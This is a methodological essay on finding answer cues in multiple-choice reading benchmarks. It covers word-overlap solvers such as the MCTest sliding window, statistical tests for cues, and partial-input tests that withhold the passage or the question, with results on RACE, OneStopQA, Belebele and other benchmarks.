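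For a 900-item benchmark, the 90% interval around the win rate extends about 2.4 points each way. To pass with a margin of 3 points, the observed rate must lie between about 24.4% and 25.6%, while a margin of 5 points allows about 22.4% to 27.6%. A benchmark of this size cannot pass with a margin of 2 points, because even a win rate of exactly 25% would need about 1,270 items.

The margin is a matter of judgment, and the author should choose it before seeing the results. A benchmark meant to separate models that differ by 2 points needs a tighter margin than one meant to separate beginners from fluent readers.

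Testing many features also increases the risk of false alarms. If an author runs 22 independent tests at the 5% level on a benchmark with no cues, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two in three. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/22, or about 0.0023. Zotos and colleagues used it when testing whether prevalence correlated with how recognizable people found the options.

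Bonferroni is often too strict for overlap features, because an option that shares many bigrams with the passage must also share many unigrams. A permutation test can account for this dependence by comparing the 22 observed standardized differences with the largest one from each reshuffle.

Either correction makes it harder to declare a cue. This is sensible when a researcher wants to report one, but it also makes real cues easier to miss, which is a problem when a benchmark author hopes to find none. Equivalence tests don't have this drawback. If the author claims balance only when every feature passes its own equivalence test, no correction is necessary.

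### Testing one word at a time

Many features besides overlap could separate correct options from distractors. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a test for any simple feature, and mostly apply it to individual words. They make the strong assumption that no single feature should carry information about the answer in a test of language understanding. For example, "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or used sarcastically. A model that relies on the word has learned reviewers' habits, but not necessarily how words combine into meaning.

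Suppose a word occurs *n* times and goes with a particular answer in a share $\hat p$ of those cases. If $p_0$ is the share expected by chance, the statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

This formula applies to the win rate, with "has the highest overlap" as the feature and $p_0$ = 0.25. A win rate of 30% on a 900-item benchmark gives a *z* of about 3.5.

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There are three possible answers, so $p_0$ is 1/3. They tested about 28,000 words at the 1% level with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a *z* of about 5. The test therefore flags a word that occurs 100 times only if it appears with one answer about 57% of the time, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. It flagged many more words than earlier methods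 had, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near".

These small imbalances seem to affect models. The researchers gave a trained model one-word inputs, using the 50 words most strongly tied to an answer and the 50 least tied to it. On SNLI, the model's average probability for that answer differed by 8 to 15 percentage points between the two groups. But one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the researchers caution that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

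Collecting more data doesn't remove a bias in how writers pair words with answers. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who drafts balanced examples but discards a fraction *r* of those in which a word appears with the "wrong" one of two answers. The word then appears with the favored answer 1/(2 − *r*) of the time. If *r* is 10%, this is 52.6% instead of 50%, a difference of half a standard error after 100 occurrences of the word and more than five after 10,000. More of these imbalances are detectable in a larger dataset because the bias stays the same size while the noise shrinks.

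A benchmark author could also use the test to find words that give away distractors. If "always" occurs in 80 options and only 8 of them are correct, the correct share is 10% against an expected 25%, and *z* is −3.1. This falls short of the Bonferroni threshold for a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but the author might still want to check those 80 options. The formula also treats every option as independent. However, a word that occurs in all four options of an item always appears in exactly one correct option, so reshuffling within items is safer here too.

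#### Should no single feature predict the answer?

Critics accept the test's arithmetic but dispute its premise that words predict answers only if a benchmark is biased. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a counterexample using a toy model of restaurant reviews. Reviewers would have to use negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones for neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" to predict whether a review is positive. No real collection of text would meet many such conditions at once, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark is flawed.

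Eisenstein would separate harmful correlations from harmless ones by asking whether changing the feature would change the answer. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment, so that correlation is worth removing. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does change the sentiment, so a model should use "delicious" as evidence. Telling the two kinds of correlation apart requires knowledge of the task, which counting can't provide.

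By this standard, an overlap cue seems worth removing. The correct option in Mara's item could be changed to "Water from the nearby stream covered the road" and still be correct, but its overlap with the passage would fall from 5/5 to 2/8.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, class word overlap as necessary but not sufficient, so even an ideal reader has to use it. They call a feature necessary if changing it would probably change the answer, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce the answer. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Replacing "actor" in one sentence with a random noun, such as "teacher", reduces the overlap, and the first sentence no longer follows from the second. Their classification depends on the replacement being random, because a random noun is rarely a synonym.

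This is a good reason not to demand that models ignore shared words, but a weaker reason not to balance a multiple-choice test. Readers need to notice that "river" occurs in both the passage and the correct option. The test writer can still give the distractors just as many shared words, as in "The river flooded the old mill". Shared words then remain necessary for understanding, but the amount of overlap no longer identifies the answer.

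Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single features achieves too little. Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both answers, yet a model can memorize the answer for each phrase without learning what "not" does. Balancing every combination of words as well would leave nothing to learn. They also think models should keep some default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, because most texts leave much unstated.

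Much of this concerns training data, so it doesn't apply to a benchmark used only for testing. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, and they recommend larger test sets for their statistical power. But their point about combinations applies to tests too. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are "who" questions, and the correct option has the highest overlap in half of those and in none of the others. The overall win rate is exactly 25%. A test-taker who chose the highest-overlap option for "who" questions, and guessed among the remaining three options for the others, would still score about 42%.

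## Solving the test by overlap alone: programs that match words and cannot read

A comparison of averages would miss the cue in the "who" questions above, because it cancels out across the benchmark. An overlap-only solver can still detect it. The solver can combine several cues and apply different rules to different kinds of question, and its accuracy can be compared with chance.

Combining weak cues can make a solver more accurate than using any one of them alone. Suppose correct options score a quarter of a standard deviation higher than distractors on each of four unrelated features, and all the scores follow a bell curve. A solver that uses any one feature will be right about 32% of the time, and one that adds the four scores will be right about 39% of the time.

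### Counting matching words

The simplest solver chooses the option with the most words in the passage, which gets Mara's original item right.

A solver's choice can depend on whether it counts an option's matching words or uses the share of the option's words that match. In the harder version of the item, the options are "The river flooded the street", "Mara opened the bakery", "Her brother kept the original ovens" and "Rent had become too expensive". A solver that counts matches picks the third option, which has six because it is the longest. By share, the first three options tie at 100%, and a solver that breaks ties at random is right a third of the time.

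In *DREAM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) ran the counting version on questions about dialogues from English exams for Chinese learners. It got 42.0% right, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among the three options.

### The sliding window

Richardson and colleagues built their solver for MCTest on a different assumption, that a correct option's words and the question's words should occur close together somewhere in the passage. The solver slides a window along the passage to find the stretch with the most matches.

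```
weight(w) = log(1 + 1 / number of times w occurs in the passage)

for each option:
    T = the distinct words in the question and the option
    L = the number of words in T

    window score = the highest total weight of words from T
                   in any run of L consecutive passage words

    Q = question words in the passage, without function words
    A = option words in the passage, without function words
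        or question words

    if Q or A is empty:
        distance = 1
    else:
        distance = steps between the closest pair of words,
                   one from Q and one from A,
                   divided by (passage length - 1)

    final score = window score - distance

choose the option with the highest final score
if options tie, choose among them at random
```

The weight makes rare words count for more. Unlike the weight log(*N*/*d*) described earlier, it depends only on the passage, so the solver doesn't need the rest of the benchmark. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once in the passage has a weight of 0.69, while "the", which occurs six times in Mara's passage, has a weight of 0.15.

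The solver gives these scores to the original item:

| Option | Window length | Window score | Distance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The river flooded the street (correct) | 10 | 2.54 | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| B. Rent had become too expensive | 11 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C. Customers complained about parking | 10 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.39 |
| D. A larger company bought it | 11 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.39 |

One of the best windows for option A is "opened the bakery in 1998. The river flooded the street". It contains "river", "flooded" and "street", which score 0.69 each, and three occurrences of "the", which score 0.15 each. The other options score 1.39 even though none of their own words match, because one window contains both "shop" and "her" from the question.

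For option A, the closest pair of words is "Mara" from the question and "river" from the option. They are seven steps apart in a 29-word passage, so the distance is 7/28, or 0.25. No words from the other options appear in the passage, so those options get the maximum distance of 1.

The harder version defeats this solver:

| Option | Window score | Distance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river flooded the street (correct) | 2.54 | 0.25 | 2.29 |
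| Mara opened the bakery | 2.39 | 0.04 | 2.35 |
| Her brother kept the original ovens | 4.47 | 0.21 | 4.25 |
| Rent had become too expensive | 1.39 | 1 | 0.39 |

The option about the ovens scores highest by a wide margin. All six of its words occur together in the passage, and the window is long enough to include "shop" as well. The score is a total rather than a proportion, so a longer copied phrase scores higher. The distance term moves the correct option from second place to third, because "Mara" is right next to "opened".

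The distance term helps on real questions. MCTest has two collections, MC160 and MC500, named for the number of stories in each. Richardson and colleagues' solver scored 55.8% on the MC160 test questions with the window alone and 66.3% with the distance term added. On MC500, the scores were 51.5% and 56.7%. The gain on DREAM was smaller, from 42.5% to 44.6%.

Richardson and colleagues told the question writers that at least two of the four questions on each story must need more than one sentence to answer, partly so that word matching would fail. But across all of MC500, the solver still got 55.5% of these questions right, compared with 60.4% of the single-sentence ones. The writers labeled the questions themselves, so some of the multi-sentence questions may not have needed several sentences. Even so, a question writer can't assume that a question is safe from word matching because its answer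 draws on two sentences.

The word matcher also outscored a more sophisticated program on both MC160 and MC500. Richardson and colleagues turned each pair of question and option into a statement, such as "James pulled pudding off of the shelves in the grocery store", and used an existing program, designed to judge whether a text supports a statement, to choose the most likely one. This program scored 59.8% on MC160 and 53.5% on MC500. Chance accuracy is 25%, so without the matcher's scores for comparison, 59.8% might have looked like decent evidence of comprehension.

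### Many windows and negated questions

Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015), in *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, improved the solver by using every window length from 2 to 30 words, instead of just one, and adding up the best scores. Short windows give high scores to copied phrases, while long ones can pick up related words several sentences apart. They also added the number of matches in the whole story to the score and kept a distance term.

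This wouldn't help with the harder version of Mara's item. With the same word weights, the option about the ovens scores at least as high as the correct one at every window length.

Smith and colleagues then added rules for particular kinds of question, including negated ones. In a question such as "What did James not eat for dinner?", the correct option may be the only food that the story never mentions, and the ordinary solver would tend to give it a low score. When a grammar-analysis program finds that the main verb is negated, the improved solver reverses the score of each word, so that more overlap makes an option less likely to win. This rule uses a reversed cue that appears only in negated questions, which an average over the whole benchmark could easily hide.

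The rule added only 0.8 points on the MC160 development questions and 0.4 on those in MC500. One reason is that negated questions are rare, making up 29 of the 600 MC500 test questions. The rule is also crude, because reversing the score works if the correct food is missing from the story, but not if the story mentions that James refused the carrots. Even with the statement-judging program added, the system got only about a third of the 29 negated questions right.

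Two other additions, stemming and software that works out what pronouns refer to, helped more on MC160. The pronoun software let the solver replace "she moved the shop" with "Mara moved the shop". The solver used this replacement only for the kinds of question where it had helped during development, such as those beginning with "who" and "where". With these additions the solver relies on a good deal of linguistic software, but it still chooses answers by counting matches.

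The full system scored 72.2% on the MC160 test questions and 62.7% on MC500. Smith and colleagues compare this with 68.0% and 59.9% for an updated version of the original solver, whose results were on the MCTest website. The 2013 paper reported lower scores for the solver, 66.3% and 56.7%. Only the improvement on MC500 was statistically significant. The gain on MC160 was larger, but its test set has only 240 questions.

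Word matching could not answer some questions. Smith and colleagues mention ones that require counting characters and one that asks for the probability of an event. Matching also helps little with "What was the first character mentioned in the story?", since the answer depends on the order of the names, not on the words near them.

### Letting a program learn the cues

All of these solvers rely on a person to decide which matches should count. A logistic regression can learn this from items with known answers. The author describes each option *i* by a list of features *x*ᵢ, such as its unigram and bigram overlap with the passage, its overlap with the question and its length. The regression gives each feature a weight and estimates the probability that the option is correct:

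$$P(i\text{ is correct})=\frac{e^{\beta\cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{\beta\cdot x_j}}$$

Here *β* is the list of weights. If the only feature is unigram overlap with the passage and its weight is 4, option A in Mara's original item gets a probability of about 95%. The regression can handle a reverse cue by learning a negative weight. To catch a cue that works only in "who" questions, the author can add a feature that equals the overlap score in those questions and zero elsewhere.

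Anything that is the same for all four options cancels out of this formula, as it does in the paired t-test. In the common bag-of-words version, the features are counts of individual words. If the program counts the words of the passage, the question and the option separately, the passage and the question add the same amount to every option's score, so only the words in the options can affect the choice. Such a regression can learn that options with "always" tend to be wrong, but it can't detect whether an option repeats the passage. A test for overlap must therefore include overlap scores as features.

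More flexible programs can learn combinations of cues. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on thousands of answered questions from DREAM. Its features included the words in each option, the sliding-window scores, and how late in the dialogue an option's words last occurred. The last feature reflects the way speakers change their minds or compromise toward the end. The classifier scored 52.8%, but some of its features drew on outside sources of general knowledge. Without these it scored 47.1% on the development questions, less than 3 points above the 44.4% scored by the sliding window with distance, a simple hand-written rule.

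### Results on seven benchmarks

The table gives results on test questions where the researchers specify them. It includes C³, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*. C³ is a set of questions from exams for learners of Chinese.

| Benchmark | Solver | Year of result | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
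| MCTest (MC160) | Sliding window with distance, updated | By 2015 | 68.0% | 25% |
| MCTest (MC160) | Smith and colleagues' system | 2015 | 72.2% | 25% |
| MCTest (MC500) | Sliding window with distance, updated | By 2015 | 59.9% | 25% |
| MCTest (MC500) | Smith and colleagues' system | 2015 | 62.7% | 25% |
| MCTest (collection not stated) | Bag-of-words regression | 2023 | 44% | 25% |
| DREAM | Most matching words | 2019 | 42.0% | 33.3% |
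| DREAM | Sliding window with distance | 2019 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| C³ | Sliding window with distance | 2019 | 43.1% | 27.2% |
| RACE | Sliding window | 2020 | 33.9% | 25% |
| OneStopQA | Sliding window | 2020 | 26.7–28.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Largest share of matching words | 2021 | 26.6% | 25% |
| Belebele | Bag-of-words regression | 2023 | 28% | 25% |

The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks have different numbers of options. DREAM questions have three options and most C³ questions have four, so 44.6% on DREAM is a weaker result than 43.1% on C³. We can adjust for this by assuming that a solver finds the answer to some questions and guesses the rest at random. The share it finds is then (accuracy − chance)/(100% − chance), which is 17% for DREAM, 22% for C³, 12% for RACE and 47% for the updated sliding window on MC500. The real share may be higher, because misleading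 matches can make a solver do worse than guessing on the other questions.

Berzak and colleagues found that the sliding window scored much higher on RACE's middle-school exams (41.2%) than on its high-school exams (31.0%), a difference hidden by the overall average. This fits Lai and colleagues' labels, which marked a larger share of the middle-school questions as answerable by word matching. A solver that got all the word-matching questions right and guessed the rest would score about 47% on the middle-school exams and 33% on the high-school ones. The sliding window scored below both figures, so it may be missing some of the questions that people judged to be simple matches.

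Berzak and colleagues got 26.7% on OneStopQA with a window length tuned on RACE, and 28.2% with one tuned on OneStopQA itself, using separate articles for tuning and testing. The second figure is odd because it is higher than the scores on all three difficulty levels (27.7%, 27.2% and 27.3%), and an overall score shouldn't be higher than all of its parts. The three scores average 27.4%. If the three versions of each question count as one, 27.4% is only 1.2 standard errors above chance, and 28.2% is 1.6 above.

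On C³, Sun and colleagues treated each Chinese character as a word because the solver did worse with word-splitting software. Someone who tries only one way of splitting the text could therefore underestimate how well overlap predicts the answer.

The table also can't show whether benchmark authors became better at avoiding overlap cues, because the later results come from different solvers and different kinds of text. The QuALITY solver, which ignores how close together the matching words are, is the crudest.

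### Is Belebele's 28% above chance?

Bandarkar and colleagues report that their bag-of-words regression scored at most 28% on Belebele, which they describe as just better than random. That is 252 correct answers out of 900, against 225 expected by chance. The standard error is 1.44 points, as for the win rate, so the result is about 2.1 standard errors above chance. A score at least this far from 25%, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time if there were no cue.

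This is weak evidence of a small cue. Rounding alone makes it uncertain, because the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 27.5% to 28.5%, which is 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors above chance.

The word "best" matters more, because if the researchers tried several versions of the regression and reported the highest score, some of the excess could be luck. With ten independent versions and no cue, the chance that at least one would get 252 or more right is nearly one in five. Versions of the same regression tend to make similar choices, so the true chance would be lower than this, but still above 4%.

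The calculation also assumes that the regression was tested on items it wasn't trained on. Bandarkar and colleagues don't say whether it was, and if it wasn't, the 28% score would be no evidence of a cue. But a regression with a separate weight for each of several thousand words could memorize most of 900 answers and would then score far above 28% on those same items. The low score suggests that they held items out or restricted the regression heavily.

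Cross-validation is the usual way to hold items out without wasting any. The author divides the benchmark into, say, five parts, trains the regression on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been tested. Belebele should be split by passage, since most of its questions share a passage with another question. Otherwise the regression could train on one question about the insect passage and be tested on the other.

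Even a genuine 28% would have little effect on how anyone uses Belebele. It amounts to only 27 more correct answers than chance, while a model that scores 90% gets 810 right. The 28% may also have little to do with overlap, because a bag-of-words regression ignores the passage. On MCTest, the regression scored 44%, well above chance but well below the sliding window, which also suggests that it missed much of the overlap cue.

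### What a score near chance rules out

When a solver scores close to 25%, its rule doesn't work on that benchmark, but a different rule might. The sliding window gets the harder version of Mara's item wrong, with or without stemming. The two-step method described earlier, which first finds the sentence closest to the question, gets it right if the program treats "moved" as a match for "move". On a benchmark made entirely of such items, the sliding window could score zero and the two-step method 100%.

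Looser matching can also pick up a cue that exact matching misses. For DREAM, Sun and colleagues extended the sliding window with word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. An option can then score well if the dialogue contains related words instead of the same ones. On the development questions, the extended solver scored 46.7% without the embeddings and 51.4% with them, although it still did not represent who did what to whom.

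Scores also depend on how the method is programmed. Liu and Lee (2020), in *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering*, wrote their own sliding window without the distance term. It scored 42.8% on the MC500 test questions, while Richardson and colleagues had reported 51.5% for the same method there. On RACE it scored 30.2%, compared with Berzak and colleagues' 33.9%. The 8.7-point gap on MC500 is larger than the whole effect an author would be looking for in a benchmark like OneStopQA.

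For this reason, it's a good idea to run a new solver on MCTest first. If it scores far below 57% on MC500 with the distance term, the program may contain a mistake, and a score near chance on the benchmark being tested would mean very little. Bandarkar and colleagues' regression scored 44% on MCTest, so it could find cues of some kind when they were there, which makes its 28% on Belebele more informative.

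Liu and Lee also found that a weak solver's guesses can be more informative than its score suggests. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on RACE without the answer key. For each question, they gave it the sliding window's three highest-scoring options as possible answers. These included the correct one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for three options picked at random. After training, BERT scored 34.0%, almost 4 points more than the sliding window. Not all of this gain came from overlap, because BERT also had the passages and had already learned a lot about English.

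A score well below chance is a warning too. If a solver that chooses the option with the highest overlap is right only 15% of the time on a large benchmark, one that avoids that option and guesses among the other three will be right about 28% of the time. Choosing the option with the lowest overlap might do even better. An author should therefore run the solver both ways, choosing the highest overlap and then the lowest, and separately on each common type of question. These checks would miss cues unrelated to word matching, such as those that helped models on QuALITY without the article.

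## Withholding the passage, the question or both

A word matcher detects only the cues its author programmed. A partial-input test, which withholds the passage, the question or both, can detect others because nobody has to specify them in advance. If answering requires the withheld part, the score should fall to about chance.

### School tests without the passages

Education researchers tested students without the passages long before anyone tested computers that way. Liang (2019), in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension*, traces the work to the 1930s. In 1964, Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 five-option questions without the passages. They got 8.34 right on average, compared with 6 expected from guessing. Tuinman ran the largest study in the early 1970s, with 9,451 American pupils in grades 4 to 6 and five widely used reading tests. Without the passages,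 average scores ranged from 32% to 50%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

Tuinman also proposed a passage dependence index for single items:

$$\text{PDI}=1-\frac{\text{share correct without the passage}}{\text{share correct with the passage}}$$

An item that 80% of pupils answer correctly with the passage and 40% without it has an index of 0.5. The index can't be expected to reach 1 on a multiple-choice test, because guessers are right a quarter of the time. If pupils without the passage only guessed, this item's index would be 1 − 25/80, or 0.69.

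The most heated argument was about the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) found that undergraduates scored well above chance without the passages. Those who did best also tended to have high verbal SAT scores. The researchers concluded that the reading questions largely measured something other than reading comprehension.

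Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, replied that students were piecing the missing passage together from its questions. The more questions about one passage students saw, the more they guessed correctly. Ordinary reading also involves looking for a coherent theme, so they thought the SAT was probably still a valid reading test. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they had chosen their answers. The most common strategies, which were also the most successful, were checking for consistency with the other questions and reconstructing the passage's main theme.

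Other questions about the same passage can reveal some of its content, but this can't fully explain why students score above chance without reading it. If Mara's test also asked "How long had the bakery been open when the flood came?", a student without the passage would know that there had been a flood. Liang describes a 1991 study in which Katz and colleagues scrambled the order of SAT main-idea questions so that related questions gave less help. The 126 undergraduates still scored above chance, with no significant drop.

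I think reconstructing a theme from a set of questions takes real skill with language, but a student who does it hasn't understood the passage, because they never saw it. A benchmark author should show the test-taker one question at a time. QuALITY has about 18 questions per article, which together would amount to a rough summary of it.

Comparing different groups of people can also mislead. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that Powers and Wilson compared 350 students who answered without the passages to 10,000 who had them, and that the groups differed by at most 21 percentage points on any item. This gap may understate how much the passages helped, because Powers and Wilson had chosen verbally able students for the smaller group, and these students might have beaten the larger group if both had seen the passages.

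Liang's own study avoids this problem. She made two forms of an English test for 343 students in Guangzhou and handed them out by seating row. Each student answered 15 questions with their passages and then 15 others without. The questions that had passages on one form had none on the other. Nobody saw the same question twice, so memory couldn't help. Students did significantly better with the passages, but the passages made the least difference on questions about main ideas and word meanings.

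How well people can answer without the passage also depends on the kind of text. Liang cites a 2012 study by Sparfeldt and colleagues, who gave 764 fourth graders questions from an international reading test. Without the texts, the children did no better than chance on two stories but beat chance on an informational text. With only the options, they never beat chance. The result for the stories supports Richardson and colleagues' decision to use fiction in MCTest.

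### Setting up the test for a model

In 2018, most papers that introduced reading benchmarks still didn't report how well a model could do without the passage or the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran both tests on five well-known datasets and urged authors to report such results routinely.

One of the five was Who-did-What, in which a model reads a news article and picks the name missing from a sentence in another article about the same events. There are 3.5 names to choose from on average. The model scored 67.0% with both the question and the article intact, 52.2% without a usable question and 41.8% without a usable article. On CNN, another set of news articles, the corresponding scores were 77.8%, 38.3% and 25.6%. CNN replaces names with codes, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the Who-did-What models had memorized facts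 about particular people.

"How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?" (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) replaced the withheld text instead of deleting it, for example by giving each passage a randomly chosen question, so the models' design didn't have to change. For a multiple-choice benchmark, I would usually delete the text, because a random passage might share words with one of the options.

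Their results also show why the full-input score can be a poor basis for comparison. On a task of filling in missing verbs from a children's book, one model scored 52.5% with the full input and 55.7% with only the question. Adding the passage didn't take any information away, so the model must have used it badly. Comparing reduced and full inputs is useful only if the model can use the full input competently.

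#### Training or prompting

Researchers can train a model on the reduced items or prompt an existing one. Training is usually a more thorough way to find question writers' habits, because the model can learn them from thousands of answered questions. Prompting needs no training data and is closer to how people test current models. It measures how well the model can answer from what it has already learned, including general knowledge and any memory of the benchmark.

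Training a model on complete items and deleting the passages only at test time is a poor way to test for shortcuts, because a low score could simply mean that the model had never seen an item without a passage.

A prompted model should be told that text is missing and that it must still choose an option. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the permitted answers matter, although its questions aren't multiple-choice. Its prompt let four small models reply "unanswerable". Without the passages, they answered 2% to 6% of SQuAD 1.1 questions correctly but 52% to 56% of those in SQuAD 2.0. That version includes many questions that the passage doesn't answer, so the models could probably score points there by replying "unanswerable".

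A reduced-input score such as 40% is hard to judge without comparisons. Useful baselines are chance accuracy and the score from always choosing the most common answer letter, which can be higher. The same model's full-input score shows how much the missing text helps. Its reduced-input score on another benchmark is also useful, because stronger models guess better.

Small samples make all of these comparisons unreliable. *SpecRead* (2026), a benchmark on computer-hardware specifications, reports that a model without the specification answered 3 of 10 questions of one type correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. *SpecRead* draws no conclusion from questions that ask the model to find a contradiction planted in the specification, since the model can't look for it without the text.

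#### Which cues remain

Each version of the test leaves different cues in place:

| What the test-taker sees | Overlap that can still help | Other sources of help |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Options with the question, options with each other | General knowledge, writers' habits |
| Passage and options | Options with the passage, options with each other | Checking which options are true |
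| Options only | Options with each other | Length, an odd one out, guessing the question |

A no-passage test misses the cue in Mara's original item, because the cue is the overlap between the options and the passage. On a benchmark full of such items, a model could score 25% without the passage, while a solver that uses only overlap could score 100% with it.

### What RoBERTa could do with parts of RACE and OneStopQA

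Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately for each of three conditions: without the passage, without the question, and without both. They also asked people to guess the answers without the passage and paid them a bonus for each correct answer.

| Test-taker and input | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full input | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa, no question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
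| RoBERTa, neither | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| People, no passage | 39.3% | 31.9% |

Most of what RoBERTa could guess without the passage came from the options. On RACE, it was 22.1 points above chance with the question and options, and 15.0 points above with the options alone. Adding the question was therefore worth about 7 points. On OneStopQA it was worth only 2.5, barely more than the standard error of 2.2 points for 486 questions. Question–option overlap is one of several ways the question could help, so it probably contributes little here. (These differences aren't strict limits, because a model that loses one cue may fall back on another.)

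On RACE, this test and an overlap-only solver also give different results about which exams are easier to answer using shortcuts. The sliding window scored 10 points higher on the middle-school exams than on the high-school ones, but RoBERTa without the passages scored almost the same on both, 46.4% and 47.3%.

#### Why the missing question matters less on OneStopQA

Models found OneStopQA harder than RACE when the passage was missing, but easier when the question was missing. Berzak and colleagues explain the second result by pointing out that a OneStopQA passage always states or directly implies the correct option, which isn't always so in RACE. A model without the question can therefore look for the option that the passage supports.

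Mara's original item has the same weakness. The passage says that the river flooded the street and doesn't mention rent, parking or a larger company, so a reader who never sees the question can still pick the right option. In the harder version, three of the four options are true according to the passage, so the reader needs the question to choose between them.

Every OneStopQA item has one distractor with no support in the passage, one that misreads the relevant text and one that draws on a different part of the passage. RoBERTa's choices show what the question contributes:

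| Option chosen | Full input | No question | No passage | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.0% | 68.8% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| Misreading of the relevant text | 8.9% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Drawn from elsewhere in the passage | 3.0% | 13.3% | 19.9% | 20.4% |
| No support in the passage | 2.1% | 2.4% | 23.9% | 24.9% |

Given the passage but no question, RoBERTa almost never chose the unsupported distractor. It chose the distractor from elsewhere in the passage more than four times as often as it did with the full input, as expected if that distractor is wrong only because it answers a different question.

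This doesn't fully explain the 68.8%. If that distractor were always a true statement, a perfect reader without the question would have to guess between it and the correct option, and score about 50%. The distractor may sometimes borrow words from the passage without being true. The correct option may also tend to state a more important point, since people write questions about important points. Simple word matching is less likely to explain the result, because the sliding window scored only about 27% on OneStopQA.

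A high no-question score is less worrying than a high no-passage score, because the model may still have had to understand the passage to tell which options were true. But the item then tests whether the reader can verify a statement, not whether they can find the answer to a particular question.

#### Removing only the relevant sentences

OneStopQA's writers marked the critical span for each question, so Berzak and colleagues could also remove just that span. RoBERTa's score then fell from 86.0% to 41.1%, only 3.9 points above its score with no passage at all. With nothing but the critical span, it scored 87.3%. The model therefore needed the marked text, and the rest of the passage helped it very little. Removing the text that supported a distractor left the score almost unchanged, at 87.2%.

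When the critical span was missing, RoBERTa chose the distractor based on another part of the passage 14.9% of the time, compared with 19.9% when it had no passage. A model that relied on word overlap should have chosen that distractor more often, because the text it was based on was usually still there. Berzak and colleagues don't explain this result. One possibility is that the model identified that text as not answering the question.

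#### People and models guess different questions

People guessed less accurately than RoBERTa and chose the unsupported distractor more often (27.5% of the time on OneStopQA, against 23.9% for RoBERTa). This distractor often appeals to general knowledge, which people have more of than RoBERTa does.

People and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of RACE questions and 12% of OneStopQA questions. This overlap, which Berzak and colleagues call fairly small, is about what we would expect if the two sets of guesses were independent. Multiplying the accuracies gives 47.1% × 39.3% = 18.5% for RACE and 37.2% × 31.9% = 11.9% for OneStopQA.

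Testing people without the passage can't replace testing models without it, or the other way round. *PoTeC* (2025), a collection of eye movements recorded while people read German textbook passages, includes four-option questions that people answered with close to 25% accuracy, or chance level, without the texts. This is good evidence that human readers needed the texts, but a trained model might still find cues that people miss.

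### How many options are really left?

Accuracy describes a whole benchmark, but the benchmark's author also needs to know which items are guessable. One correct guess is weak evidence that an item is guessable, because random guessing gets a quarter of sound items right. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023), in *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, look instead at how confident a model is without the passage.

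If the model gives option *y* the probability *P*(*y*), the entropy of its answer, in bits, is

$$H=-\sum_{y}P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

and the effective number of options is

$$N=2^{H}$$

A completely uncertain model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, so *N* is 4. If it gives two options 50% each, *N* is 2. If it gives one option 100%, *N* is 1.

Suppose a model that hasn't seen the passage assigns probabilities to the options in Mara's original item: 40% for the rent, 30% for the flood, 20% for parking and 10% for the takeover. The entropy is 1.85 bits and *N* is 3.6, so the question has lost little of its difficulty. For "What could people buy at Mara's bakery?", the model might give bread 97% and the other three options 1% each, which makes *N* only 1.2.

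They also measure how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty:

$$I=H_{\text{without passage}}-H_{\text{with passage}}$$

If the passage raises the probability the model assigns to the flood to 97%, with 1% for each of the other options, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits and *I* is 1.6 bits. For the bread question, the model already assigned a high probability to one option without the passage, so *I* is about zero. True mutual information is an average over possible passages and can't be negative, but this estimate for a single item can be. Liusie and colleagues found a few negative values, often where the passage contradicted general knowledge.

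Neither measure uses the answer key. A model that was wrongly 97% sure of the rent would also have an *N* of 1.2. The probabilities must therefore be calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The researchers adjusted their models' probabilities for overconfidence before calculating *N*.

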